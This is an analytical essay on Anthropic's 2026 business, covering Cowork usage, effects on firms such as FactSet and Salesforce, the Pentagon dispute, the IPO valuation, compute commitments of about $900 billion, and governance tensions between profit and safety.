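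Lorica (2026) writes in *Anthropic's IPO* that customers are moving beyond direct model access and buying Anthropic's finished products. This may well be true, but the split between usage and subscription revenue cannot confirm it, because a company that switched from a program it had built on Claude to Cowork on an Enterprise plan would still pay mostly for usage.

Anthropic says enterprise users who do not write code spend less than $75 a month on average, Rijo reports. At that rate, a company with 1,000 such employees would pay Anthropic less than $900,000 a year. The hypothetical software vendor with 1,000 seats at $100 a month was charging $1.2 million a year.

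If the $75 includes the $20 seat, $55 is left for usage. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 for every million tokens it reads and $20 for every million it writes, so $55 would cover 10 million tokens read and 750,000 written. An agent may reread the same material at every step, and rereading a 50-page contract of roughly 33,000 tokens 300 times would use up the 10 million. If each task takes 20 steps, the employee gets about 15 such tasks a month.

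The real number could be several times higher because Anthropic charges less for text that Claude has recently read, and using a cheaper model would raise it further. Still, the average office user was probably giving Claude one or a few tasks each working day, which fits Anthropic's April report that people were using Cowork mostly for the work around their main jobs.

Anthropic would need about 3.9 million office users at $75 a month each to earn a tenth of its revenue from the past twelve months. If all 470,000 Deloitte employees used Claude at that rate, they would bring in $423 million a year, or 1.2% of that revenue. Sales to programmers and to companies building their own products on Claude almost certainly still make up most of Anthropic's revenue.

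Anthropic also told investors that adoption of Cowork had "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point". Claude Code launched as a preview in February 2025, when Anthropic's run-rate revenue was around a ninth of what it was when Cowork appeared, so Anthropic could offer Cowork to far more existing customers from the start. The comparison shows that office workers were willing to try an agent, but a product can gain users faster than Claude Code did and still earn much less per user.

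### Card data and surveys

Payment records offer a check on Anthropic's own counts. In April, more businesses were paying Anthropic than OpenAI for the first time, according to data from Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software. Ramp has no obvious reason to favour either company. But its figure counts businesses rather than dollars, so a design studio with one $20 subscription counts as much as a bank with thousands of users. A business can also pay both companies, so Anthropic could pass OpenAI without taking its customers.

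The Ramp data also don't show why businesses were paying. Cowork became generally available in April, but companies that signed up that month could just as well have wanted Claude Code.

Surveys can in principle do better, because buyers can report what they use Claude for. Menlo Ventures regularly surveys companies about their AI spending, but it invests in Anthropic and gains if buyers believe Claude is ahead. The Ramp data and the revenue in Anthropic's filing deserve more weight.

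### The Pentagon's designation

In the same weeks as the February launch, Anthropic was in a dispute with the American government. It had refused to let the military use Claude for all lawful purposes, because it objected to mass surveillance of Americans and to fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The label marks a supplier as a possible danger to national security, and private companies that work for the military may have to keep the supplier's products out of that work.

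The courts have disagreed about the government's two parallel designations of Anthropic, which were made under different laws. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic on one, finding that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. In September a divided appeals court panel in Washington upheld the other, which the August ruling had not removed. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the panel's ruling still stood in mid-November.

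Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the case ends. It said customers might delay buying, decide not to buy or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic did not quantify any sales it had already lost.

Any loss of business customers appears to have been small compared with the growth. The number of million-dollar customers doubled between February and early April, just after the designation. But losses in one industry might not show in the total. If 30 defence contractors had left while 530 other companies joined, the count would still have gone from 500 to 1,000. The totals also don't show whether Anthropic would have grown even faster without the dispute.

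### Staffing at companies that use Claude

There is much less evidence about jobs than about spending. Customers tend to report time saved. PwC, for example, reported that the time needed for an underwriting process (deciding whether to insure someone and at what price) had fallen from ten weeks to ten days.

Sacra cites this as a sign of how much companies might spend on such projects, but it gives no staff numbers. The fall from ten weeks to ten days doesn't show whether the insurer needs fewer underwriters. Suppose each case used to need 40 hours of work, spread over ten weeks because people were waiting for documents. If Claude removed only the waiting, the insurer would need as many underwriters as before. If it also cut the work to 10 hours, the insurer could handle four times as many cases with the same staff, or the same number of cases with a quarter of the staff.

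The customers in Anthropic's April post describe changes in who does a task. Nick Benyo, a software engineer, said employees were now building their own charts and dashboards, which had previously needed specialist software or "an engineer's help". This could free engineers for work the company had been putting off, or eventually reduce the demand for them. Benyo did not mention any change in the number of engineers.

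The amounts that large companies spend on Claude suggest that early effects on staffing would be hard to see. A company with $20 billion in annual expenses that spends less than 0.1% of them on Claude pays under $20 million. If each employee costs $150,000 a year, the company could recover that by employing about 133 fewer people. In a workforce of 50,000, it could do so by leaving vacancies unfilled, and outsiders couldn't distinguish that from normal turnover.

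Anthropic is one of the few heavy users with public figures. Claude writes a large and growing share of its code. According to Lorica, Anthropic now brings in over $6.6 million a year per employee, up from $1.4 million the year before. Anthropic still had to hire, and the latest figure implies about 5,300 employees. Its revenue was growing so fast that it could need far fewer people per dollar of sales and still add staff. An insurer whose sales grow by 3% a year, however, would not need to hire anyone if Claude made its employees 3% more productive.

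## Whether software and data companies lost business

The software and data companies whose shares fell in February mostly kept growing. Thomson Reuters, FactSet, LSEG and Salesforce all reported higher sales in their latest results than a year earlier, and each raised a forecast after the selloff. RELX, which owns LexisNexis, also reported "strong underlying revenue growth" over nine months in its *TRADING UPDATE* (2026).

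| Company | What the figure covers | Growth on a year earlier | Forecast for the full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | All sales, July to September | 10% | Raised from about 8% to between 8.5% and 9% |
| FactSet | Yearly value of subscriptions at the end of August | 7% | Raised in March, then beaten |
| LSEG | Data and analytics, July to September | 5.2% | Raised to at least 8% for the whole company |
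| Salesforce | All sales, August to October | 13%, or about 8% without a large acquisition | Raised slightly, to between 11% and 12% |

### Legal and financial data

Thomson Reuters faced the most direct competition from Anthropic's legal plugin, but on 3 November it reported that its third-quarter sales to legal professionals had grown 9%, to $788 million. The company's total sales grew 10%, raised slightly by a 23% jump in one-off sales. Recurring sales, which are mostly subscriptions and make up 88% of the total, grew 8%. They are a better measure of whether the company lost business to Anthropic, since a law firm that preferred Claude would cancel its subscription.

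AI developers were also paying Thomson Reuters for licences to train models on its Reuters news agency's articles. These licences helped raise the agency's sales by 12%, according to trend's *Thomson Reuters steigert Umsatz und hebt Jahresziele an* (2026). The agency makes up only about an eighth of the company's sales, so the licences cannot account for much of the total growth.

Most of the increase in Thomson Reuters's forecast probably came from leaving out its print business, which had been shrinking for years. The company had just sold 51% of that business. It kept its forecast for its three main divisions where it had been in August. Leaving out a shrinking product raises a company's growth rate even if nothing else changes. For example, if 6% of a company's sales come from a product that shrinks by 6% a year and the rest grow by 9%, total sales grow by 8.1%. Without that product,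 they grow by 9%.

Before the selloff, FactSet expected to add between $100 million and $150 million of yearly subscriptions in the twelve months to August 2026. On 31 March, eight weeks after its shares fell, it raised the forecast to between $130 million and $160 million (FactSet, 2026). It added $168 million, according to *FactSet Research Systems Q4 Earnings Call Highlights* (Hupp, 2026).

FactSet expects subscriptions to grow by 5% to 6.5% in the year to August 2027, a forecast it repeated in November (dpa-AFX's *FactSet Reaffirms FY27 Outlook* (2026)). That is less than the 7% it had just achieved. But its first forecast for the previous year worked out to about 4% to 6%, so FactSet may be cautious again.

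FactSet's revenue rose 6.7% over the year, but its operating profit before unusual items rose only about 1.5%. Josh Warren, the finance chief, said profit grew more slowly because of spending on computer systems and security, and bonuses for the staff who had sold the extra subscriptions. The bonuses resulted from higher sales, but the spending on systems is harder to judge because FactSet may need some of it to keep up with AI companies.

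LSEG's 5.2% growth in data and analytics is a better guide to the effect of AI than its overall growth of 8.8%. Much of the overall growth came from running markets, and a bank that moved its analysts to Claude would still trade bonds. Income from running markets rose 12.5%, which LSEG's *Q3 2026 Trading Update* attributes partly to economic and political uncertainty. LSEG's subscription businesses as a whole grew 6.6%, and the company expected them to grow about half a percentage point faster in 2026 than in 2025.

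More than two-thirds of LSEG's 50 largest customers had connected to its data through the Model Context Protocol, though some may have been using another company's AI rather than Claude. LSEG said it expected AI to contribute more to revenue "over time". It agreed to buy Octus, which supplies information on private credit, for $3.5 billion. The purchase would give LSEG more data that a competitor could not easily replace.

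### Salesforce's slower long-term contracts

Salesforce's sales rose 13% to $11.6 billion in the three months to October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). But $470 million of that came from Informatica, a data management company Salesforce had bought since the same quarter of 2025. Without Informatica, sales still grew about 8%, slightly slower than the 9% that Salesforce (2025) reported a year earlier. Subscription sales alone grew about 10% in both years.

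Salesforce's contracts give more reason for concern. The company reports how much customers have agreed to pay for products it has not yet delivered. *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13% 上调全年营收指引中值* (东方财富网, 2026) gives the latest totals. Subtracting the sales due within a year from the overall total leaves those due later.

| Contracted sales still to deliver | October 2025 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
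| Due within 12 months | $29.4 billion | $33.6 billion | 14% |
| Due later | $30.1 billion | $31.7 billion | 5% |

The part due later had grown by roughly 13% the year before. Customers may be signing shorter contracts because they don't know how many seats they will need in 2028. Many large contracts may also be close to renewal, in which case the figure should recover when customers sign again.

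Salesforce also sells its own agents, called Agentforce, which could replace income from lost seats. Agentforce was bringing in more than $1.5 billion a year by the second quarter, about 3% of Salesforce's expected sales for the year. Faisal (2026) reports in *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* that the company then stopped publishing the figure. It now publishes the number of tasks its AI completes, which rose from 4 billion to 7.2 billion in one quarter. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) notes that Salesforce had restated the earlier figure.

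If Agentforce's income had grown as fast as the number of tasks, it would have reached about $2.7 billion a year. Most companies would want to publish a figure that high, so income probably grew more slowly, either because Salesforce charges little for many of the tasks or because the count includes AI features already covered by customers' per-user subscriptions.

### Seats and payment by use

Salesforce does not publish a seat count with its results, but FactSet does report its own user count. FactSet reported 239,863 users at the end of November 2025 and 241,352 three months later. FactSet's *Form 8-K* (2026) shows more than 247,000 at the end of May, about 3% more than six months earlier.

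Wealth managers and dealmakers accounted for most of the increase between December and February. Subscriptions from both groups were still growing by 9% a year in the summer, compared with 5% for institutional investors. Anthropic had made plugins for investment banking, private equity and wealth management, so an early loss of seats would have been least surprising among these customers.

The rise in users doesn't fit well with either the partnership view or the replacement view, because both allow for agents reducing the number of seats. It may be too early for that to happen. The user count will also become less useful as FactSet moves customers from paying per seat to company-wide agreements. A bank that has already paid for everyone can give a login to an analyst who needs it twice a year, which adds a user but no revenue.

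FactSet quickly moved customers to company-wide agreements and contracts of at least three years, which together covered most of the subscription value renewed in the three months to August. Managers said prices had broadly held. FactSet kept more than 95% of its subscription value from year to year both before and after the selloff, but retention could still have fallen within that range, for example from 98% to 96%.

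More than 650 clients had signed up for FactSet's connector or were trying it by the end of August. Requests for data were seven times higher than in the previous quarter, while the value of all subscriptions rose about 3.5%. AI products accounted for about $9 million, a little over a tenth, of the $86 million in subscriptions FactSet added that quarter.

Sanoke Viswanathan, FactSet's chief executive, said that most workstation customers who added the connector had increased their total spending. This supports the partnership view better than the number of connections does, because a bank that planned to replace its workstations with Claude would have been more likely to cut its spending. But as with FactSet's earlier figures, banks that were already expanding may have been the first to sign up.

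### What long contracts can hide

Customers usually cut seats only at renewal, so nine months of results might not show the start of a serious decline. The table shows how much of the decline could be missing from those results. It assumes that a software company's contracts would have grown by 10% over a year if nobody had cut seats, that customers began cutting 20% of their seats at renewal nine months ago, and that renewals are spread evenly through the year.

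| Customers that cut seats when they renew | Growth with one-year contracts | Growth with three-year contracts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One in four | 5.9% | 8.6% |
| All | −6.5% | 4.5% |

With three-year contracts, only a quarter of customers have renewed after nine months. If one in four of those cut seats, growth would fall from 10% to 8.6%, a drop that a price rise or a good month could easily hide. If every customer cut seats when it renewed, growth would fall by more than half, even with three-year contracts.

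The 2026 results are therefore strong evidence against a sudden, general loss of customers, but much weaker evidence against a slow one. FactSet's subscription value adjusts when a contract changes, so it should show cuts sooner than revenue does, and its growth rose slightly from 6.7% in February to 7% in August. But FactSet's longer contracts can also delay any cuts, because a bank that signed for three years in 2026 may be unable to reduce its payments until 2029.

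Higher prices can hide lost seats too. If a software company raises its price by 8% and loses 4% of its seats, its revenue still grows by 3.7%. Thomson Reuters, LSEG and Salesforce do not separate the two effects in their headline figures. Customers might also cut seats for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a hiring freeze. And a customer that leaves for an AI product may have chosen one from a company other than Anthropic.

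### How the replacement and partnership views did

Fewer seats and lower renewal payments would have supported the replacement view, especially at companies that rely more on their software than on data they own. Salesforce came closest to this pattern. It was the only one of the four companies whose growth had slowed, and its customers' long-term commitments grew much less than before. Its sales still grew by about 8% excluding Informatica, so its results show at most a modest slowdown, which agents may or may not have caused.

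The data companies did better than the stronger versions of the replacement view implied. Thomson Reuters' legal customers spent more, and FactSet gained users and subscriptions. FactSet also reported steady or rising payments under company-wide agreements, as the partnership view predicted.

But payments would probably also have been steady if Claude had made little difference. AI products accounted for only about a tenth of FactSet's new subscriptions, and LSEG expected most of its income from AI to come later. These companies would probably have grown in 2026 without Anthropic as a partner. So far, there is better evidence that Claude did not take their customers than that it brought them many new ones.

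### Share prices after the selloff

FactSet's shares kept falling in the spring even though its business was growing. The first two prices below are the averages FactSet paid to buy back its shares. The last is from InTickers' *FactSet Research Systems Inc. (FDS) Stock Analysis*.

| Period | Price per FactSet share | Yearly value of subscriptions at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to February 2026 | $250.14 | $2.45 billion |
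| March to May 2026 | $219.21 | $2.49 billion |
| Early October 2026 | $266.00 | $2.56 billion (end of August) |

The average price FactSet paid for its own shares fell 12% from winter to spring, while its subscriptions rose 1.5%. By October the shares had gained 21% from the spring average. They may not have recovered all their losses, because the winter average may include shares FactSet bought after the price fell in early February.

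FactSet spent $203 million on its own shares between March and May. At the lower share price, that bought about 926,000 shares, when it would have bought roughly 812,000 at the winter price. Buybacks raise earnings per share by reducing the number of shares, which helps explain why FactSet's adjusted earnings per share rose 6% over the year while its operating profit barely grew. Earnings per share are therefore a poor measure of whether AI is hurting the business.

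Even at $266 a share, investors were not expecting much growth from FactSet. The company forecast adjusted earnings of about $19.45 a share for the year to August 2027, according to StockStory's *FactSet (NYSE:FDS) Posts Better-Than-Expected Sales In Q3 CY2026* (2026). If investors want a return of 10% a year, the standard valuation formula implies that they expect profit to grow by about 2.7% a year indefinitely. No company can grow by 7% forever, so some gap between the two rates is normal, but FactSet's growth could slow a lot and still justify the price.

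The other companies also disappointed investors or analysts despite good sales. Thomson Reuters' sales grew 10% in the third quarter, but its earnings per share fell short of analysts' targets, according to Baystreet.ca's *Thomson Reuters’ Financial Results Miss Wall Street Targets*. Salesforce's shares dropped more than 10% after its December results because its forecast for the next quarter disappointed investors, Faisal reports. Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*, also blames the forecast.

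Salesforce expected sales to grow 8% to 10% that quarter, down from 13%. Much of the slowdown is due to the timing of its Informatica purchase, which it completed in November 2025. Informatica's sales will be in most of the year-earlier quarter as well as the new one, so they will add much less to growth. Analysts knew this and had still hoped for more.

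## Whether revenue can support the valuation and the computing bills

Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose nearly sixfold, from $14 billion at the time of the Series G in February 2026 to $81 billion at the end of October. Its valuation had risen only about fourfold when it sold shares to the public in November, so those shares were cheaper relative to revenue than the ones it had sold privately in February. Two weeks later, the shares were about as expensive relative to revenue as in February, although Anthropic was growing more slowly.

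### From the Series H to the stock market

Anthropic's next private round, the Series H, raised $65 billion in late May at a valuation of $965 billion. Futurum reports that run-rate revenue had passed $47 billion by then. *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that the company sent the SEC a confidential draft of its S-1 on 1 June. The public version followed on 26 October.

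Over the summer, investors had expected the listing to value Anthropic at $2 trillion. By mid-November the Nasdaq 100 index had fallen 13% from its October peak, and Anthropic was offering its shares at $70 to $78 each, which implied a much lower valuation. But *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) reports that orders came to nearly seven times the shares available. On 18 November Anthropic set the price at $83 and sold 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million. *Anthropic IPO breaks records, raises $81.3 billion at $83 per share* (Manasvi, 2026) reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous listing.

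Existing shareholders received about $2 billion of that for selling 23.6 million of the shares, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company received $79.4 billion before fees. Seven business partners, including Google and Nvidia, also agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026).

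Anthropic must have split its shares between February and November, so the $83 price can't be compared directly with the $259.14 that most Series G investors paid. The February price implied about 1.5 billion shares and the November price about 18 billion, an increase too large to have come from selling new shares. A ten-for-one split would fit, and would mean the February investors paid the equivalent of about $26 per share.

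The shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, 19 November (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The next week they fell as low as $73.85, then recovered to close at $106.45 on 30 November (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). By 3 December they had reached $121, a gain of 46% in five days (*Anthropic-Aktie*, 2026). On the morning of 4 December they touched a record $124.17, then dropped to $114.44 (TMTPost, *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*).

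Customers' spending cannot have changed enough in two weeks to explain those swings. One likely cause is that Anthropic will join the Nasdaq 100 on 21 December. Funds that track the index will then have to buy the shares, and some traders may have bought shares early to sell to them.

The table compares the valuation with run-rate revenue at each step. The November figure is "fully diluted", meaning it counts both existing shares and those that employees and lenders have a right to receive. The December figure assumes the same number of shares.

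| Date | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Valuation as a multiple of run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series G, February | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| Series H, late May | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| Listing at $83, 18 November | $1.49 trillion | $81 billion | 18 |
| Trading at $121, 3 December | About $2.17 trillion | $81 billion (end of October) | 27 |

The last multiple is probably a little too high, because sales have had a month to grow since October. If the run rate had reached $90 billion by early December, the multiple would be 24.

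Even so, the December price is harder to justify than the February price was. The run rate grew by about 40% a month between February and May, but only about 11% a month between May and October. An investor who pays the same multiple for slower growth has to wait longer for revenue to catch up with the price.

Growth had not clearly recovered by October either. Third-quarter sales were equivalent to $68 billion a year, which is best read as the annual rate in mid-August. That rate rose to $81 billion by the end of October, or roughly 7% a month for about two and a half months. If sales were nearly flat until September, as Blodget estimated, most of the rise came in October, which would fit the recovery that Mowshowitz expected.

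### Three answers to whether Anthropic makes money

Anthropic first put its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, then reported a final figure of $17.0 billion in its amended filing of 2 November. It reported three results for the quarter, depending on which costs it counted: a profit of $2.5 billion, a loss of $0.6 billion and a loss of $23.3 billion.

| Measure, July to September 2026 | Result | What it counts |
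|---|---|---|
| Adjusted operating income | $2.5 billion profit | Running costs, without pay in shares or charges for matching employees' charitable donations |
| Operating income | $0.6 billion loss | All running costs |
| Net income | $23.3 billion loss | Running costs, plus changes in the value of notes, interest and tax |

Most of the gap between the last two comes from Anthropic's convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Suppose a lender provides a $1 billion loan that can convert into shares worth $1 billion at the time. If the company's valuation then quadruples, those shares are worth $4 billion. Under accounting rules, the company must record the extra $3 billion as an expense, even though it has paid out no cash.

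EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) puts this expense and a few similar ones at $21.9 billion for the quarter. Anthropic reported a bigger loss because investors thought it was worth more. Some of its lenders reported corresponding gains. Amazon held $42.2 billion of the notes, according to Fortune (2026), and booked $16.8 billion of gains on its Anthropic investments in the first quarter.

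The same kind of charge explains most of the $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of the year. The charge recurred as the valuation kept rising and will stop only when the notes have become shares, although Stan calls much of that loss a one-off. When lenders convert the notes, other shareholders will own a smaller part of the company. The fully diluted valuation already includes that dilution, which doesn't affect whether Anthropic can pay its suppliers.

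The adjusted measure, by contrast, is too generous. Anthropic's donation charges came to $2.0 billion, which leaves about $1 billion of pay in shares. Employees who did not receive shares would want more cash, so share pay is a normal cost of running the business. Excluding the donation charges is easier to justify, because Anthropic could end the scheme without losing customers.

Operating income is the best guide of the three, and by that measure Anthropic was close to breaking even. It lost $1.7 billion in the first quarter, made $974 million in the second and lost $567 million in the third. Over the nine months it lost less than 4 cents per dollar of revenue, compared with about $1.76 in 2025.

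Mowshowitz calls Anthropic profitable because it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. It also had an operating loss of $693 million in that period, which is possible because paying employees in shares uses no cash and customers sometimes pay in advance. Newsday's *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), an Associated Press report, calls the company unprofitable under standard accounting rules, which is also correct.

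The return to a loss in the third quarter matters more than the choice of label. Running costs rose 66% from the second quarter, while revenue rose 47%. Rijo reports that Anthropic blamed the donation charges and $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice. Short-term computing costs "significantly more" than computing under long contracts. If Anthropic had paid a third less for this capacity, it would have saved about $1.7 billion and made an operating profit of $1.1 billion.

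### Sales through cloud companies

Anthropic counts the full price customers pay through cloud companies as revenue, including the share those companies keep. This raises its reported revenue but not its profit. Suppose a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company that keeps $20, and running Claude for that customer costs $15. Anthropic reports $100 in revenue instead of $80, but it has $65 left after these costs either way.

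| | Counted gross | Counted net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Cost of running Claude | $15 | $15 |
| Cloud company's share, as a marketing cost | $20 | Not counted |
| Left for everything else | $65 | $65 |

The choice does affect ratios, but only modestly. Cloud companies handled 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If they kept 20% of that amount, as in the example, net revenue would have been about $30 billion instead of $33.2 billion, and the listing price would have been about 20 times the run rate instead of 18. The same adjustment applies to February's multiple.

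### $900.9 billion of commitments

Anthropic has promised to pay suppliers far more than it earns. In an amended filing on 10 November, it reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

| When payment falls due | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
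| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| Mostly 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

The first year's bill is slightly more than Anthropic would earn if every quarter matched the third quarter of 2026. From late 2027, the average bill is about 45% higher than October's run rate. Revenue therefore has to grow quickly just to cover payments Anthropic has already agreed to make.

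The total has also grown quickly. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (KSL) reports that in September Reuters saw a confidential draft that put the computing plan at $518 billion or more over a decade with six partners, mostly under deals Anthropic could not cancel. The November total covers more kinds of agreement, so only part of the increase is new spending.

Anthropic must pay some of the money even if it never uses the computing. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic pays only as the companies deliver the capacity, so payment is delayed if a data centre is late. Google's minimum is nearly five times what all seven partners agreed to invest in November.

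About $213.8 billion of the commitments came with a right to cancel or unmet conditions, EconoTimes reports. But the total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expected to pay under agreements without fixed amounts. The two roughly offset each other if sales grow. If sales stall, Anthropic could save money on the first group and may be able to take less capacity under the second.

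Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said in December 2025 that Anthropic has to order computing capacity years before it knows how much customers will buy. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not be able to pay. He said the company planned around a low-growth forecast, near the 10th percentile, that it expected to beat about nine times in ten.

In the third quarter, Anthropic had to rent expensive computing at short notice because it had ordered too little. Nolan reports that the company expects to replace those rentals with cheaper long-term capacity, including its own dedicated infrastructure. Long contracts therefore reduce Anthropic's costs as long as it uses what it has ordered.

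### If sales grow or stall

Anthropic also had $146.6 billion to draw on at the end of September, including a credit line, and received $105.4 billion from the November share sales, before fees. Its existing debt of $6.2 billion is small by comparison.

The example below starts with that $252 billion. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on running Claude for customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research, according to Kahn. All its other operating costs came to about 30% of revenue. The example assumes this share stays the same, leaving 70% of revenue for computing, and that the bills due after September 2027 are spread evenly.

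In the first case, sales stay at October's run rate of $81 billion a year. In the second, they reach $100 billion in the first year and then grow by 50% a year. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Period | Computing bill | Revenue if sales stall | Money left | Revenue if sales grow | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to September 2027 | 71 | 81 | 238 | 100 | 251 |
| Year to September 2028 | 117 | 81 | 178 | 150 | 239 |
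| Year to September 2029 | 117 | 81 | 117 | 225 | 279 |
| Year to September 2030 | 117 | 81 | 57 | 338 | 398 |
| October to December 2030 | 29 | 20 | 41 | 127 | 458 |

Anthropic gets through 2030 in both cases. If revenue stalls, it uses up $211 billion, about as much as it raised in the Series G, the Series H and the November sales together. The known bills shrink after 2030, so the most dangerous years are 2028 to 2030. Cancelling some of the $213.8 billion would make those years easier.

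If sales fell to $40 billion a year, about half October's run rate, Anthropic would run out of money in early 2030. A fall that large could come from lower prices as well as lost customers. Anthropic would then struggle to raise more money, because investors would see the same sales figures.

The growth case seems to understate Anthropic's computing bills, because a company with $338 billion of sales would almost certainly need more computing than Anthropic has ordered so far. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had about $1.35 of sales for every dollar it spent on computing, and the growth case raises that to nearly $2.90 in its last full year. More efficient models and using a smaller share of its computing for research could achieve part of that increase, but Anthropic would probably also have to sign more contracts, and much of the $458 billion would go to pay for them.

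Stalled sales would also affect the suppliers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft would still be owed their minimum payments, but they would have to worry about whether Anthropic could make them, and their own shareholders would notice. Senator Elizabeth Warren warned Amodei in an October letter that the listing could bring risk into the financial system. Anthropic could get through several years of flat sales, which makes a sudden failure less likely, but a large drop in its share price would now hurt ordinary investors as well as private funds.

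### What the share price requires

Anthropic could cover its computing bills and still not earn enough to justify its valuation. In June, PitchBook calculated that to justify even the $965 billion Series H valuation, Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 and a gross margin of 40% to 50%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing a product.

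Sales in the growth case reach about $380 billion in 2030, which is within that range. But investors have since paid more. If the revenue required rises in proportion to the price, the listing valuation of $1.49 trillion would require roughly $530 billion to $690 billion in 2030, and the $121 share price would require $780 billion to $1 trillion. Even reaching $530 billion would take growth of about 67% a year from October's run rate.

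This scaling is rough, and the required revenue would be lower if Anthropic kept more of each dollar than PitchBook assumed, which it may well do. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on running Claude for customers, about 15% of first-half revenue, which implies a gross margin of 85%. Before Anthropic published its accounts, PitchBook had estimated 44% for the second quarter. But a high gross margin is less impressive when research computing costs four times as much as serving customers. Anthropic needs that research because most of its revenue comes from models less than six months old.

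Anthropic can probably pay its computing bills for several years, but its valuation depends on growth that few large companies have sustained. In February, investors had to believe that a $14 billion run rate would keep multiplying, and it did. That belief is much harder to justify at $81 billion, because each further doubling requires customers to spend far more.

PitchBook also estimated that if competition pushed the gross margin below 35%, the $965 billion valuation would fall 70% to 81%, to between $183 billion and $290 billion. That is below the $380 billion Series G valuation.

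### Profit and the public benefit

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it would not always put their profits first. Its directors must weigh its stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. In the prospectus, the company also asked buyers not to think of their purchase "in purely transactional terms", according to the Financial Times report that Dina summarises.

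The law lets the directors give up some profit for safety but does not set the amount. They could satisfy the duty by delaying a dangerous model for a year, or by carefully considering a delay and deciding against it. Newsday calls the arrangement "uncharted territory" for companies this valuable.

Outside shareholders will find it hard to force changes because they have little control over the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects and removes a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders together hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. An activist fund with a tenth of the ordinary shares could complain about safety spending but could not replace the directors.

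The trust is less independent than that sounds. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can overrule it if they act together, and that it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Many founders and employees have most of their wealth in Anthropic shares, so the people best placed to protect the company's purpose from financial pressure are among those who would gain most from a higher share price.

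Mowshowitz also argues that the filing plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. The filing mentions the risk to human survival only briefly and treats most problems with controlling AI as ordinary engineering. He thinks Anthropic wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. Lawyers write a prospectus to inform investors and limit lawsuits, so it is a poor guide to a company's full view of safety. The omission is still notable because Anthropic had to use the filing to tell buyers about costs that could reduce their profits.

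According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's central business plan in the filing is to have AI speed up the development of better AI, and the company expects to lose to competitors if this fails. In November it added a warning that it might "imminently" reach a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for adding safety measures as models become more capable. The threshold is reached when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. Rijo reports that reaching it would help Anthropic commercially and also trigger extra safety rules.

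If those rules required Anthropic to hold back its next model for six months, the company would still owe suppliers about $35 billion over that time. Its sales would probably suffer, because they depend heavily on new models. Anthropic could afford one such delay with the money it has, but the cost gives its managers a strong reason to decide that a shorter delay, or none, would be safe enough.

Amodei said in September that the whole industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not adopt the rest of its proposals for slowing development unless competitors do too. The safety argument for this condition is that a careful company that stops alone may only let a less careful one take the lead. Anthropic would also prefer this condition for purely commercial reasons, because its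 customers would have no newer model to switch to if every company slowed down.

Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for all lawful purposes is still the best evidence that it will give up business for its principles. It lost government work as a result and may have put off other customers. But the refusal restricted only one customer's use of Claude, and Anthropic could keep releasing models to everyone else. Delaying a major model while competitors released theirs would put far more of its revenue at risk.
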